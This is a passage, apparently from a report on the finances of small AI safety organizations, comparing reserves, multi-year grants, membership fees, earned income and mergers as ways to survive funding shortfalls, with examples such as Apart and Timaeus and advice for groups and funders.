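| Larger reserves | Saving €30,000 a year, half the cost of one job, for five years to add six months | Forethought had about a year to raise more; Apart had weeks |
| Multi-year core grants | No direct cost to the group, but the funder gives up flexibility | The European AI & Society Fund renews groups for two years; FTX failed to pay what it had promised |
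| Membership fees | 1,200 members paying €50 a year to raise €60,000 | No prominent example; AI Safety Poland's Slack had 120 monthly users |
| Earned income | €600,000 of contracts a year at a 10% surplus to raise €60,000 | Sponsorship and paid research did not spare Apart an emergency appeal |
| Merger | Legal costs and loss of control, to save perhaps €30,000 a year in shared costs | Timaeus merged with Resolution, which is now very well funded |

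Multi-year core grants offer the most security for the least effort, but the funder decides whether to give them. Reserves are more dependable because the money is already in the bank. They are hard to build from public grants, which only reimburse costs, and India's new rule on installments limits them further. A funder that wants a group to survive without its support could pay for reserves with a one-time grant of €150,000 that the group may spend only if it loses other income.

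Earned income works best for groups that already have something to sell, such as tests of AI models. The hypothetical group's target of €600,000 in contracts is twice its budget, so seeking a surplus this way would turn it into a different organization. Membership fees could cover a volunteer group's meetups but not a research team's salaries. A merger helps with administration and fundraising, but if both groups have the same main funder, they would be just as vulnerable to losing it after they merge.

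Two smaller changes cost almost nothing. A group can ask its funders for grants that end at different times of the year, so that it never has to replace all its income at once. It can also decide in advance at what bank balance it will stop hiring and when it will give staff notice, so that it acts while it still has enough money to treat them fairly.

Funders can help by telling applicants when money is short. Hepburn argued that such a warning would have helped more than a faster decision, because the individual donor might then have provided funding. Two years later, Apart also misjudged the Long-Term Future Fund's finances and lost time it could have spent looking for money elsewhere.
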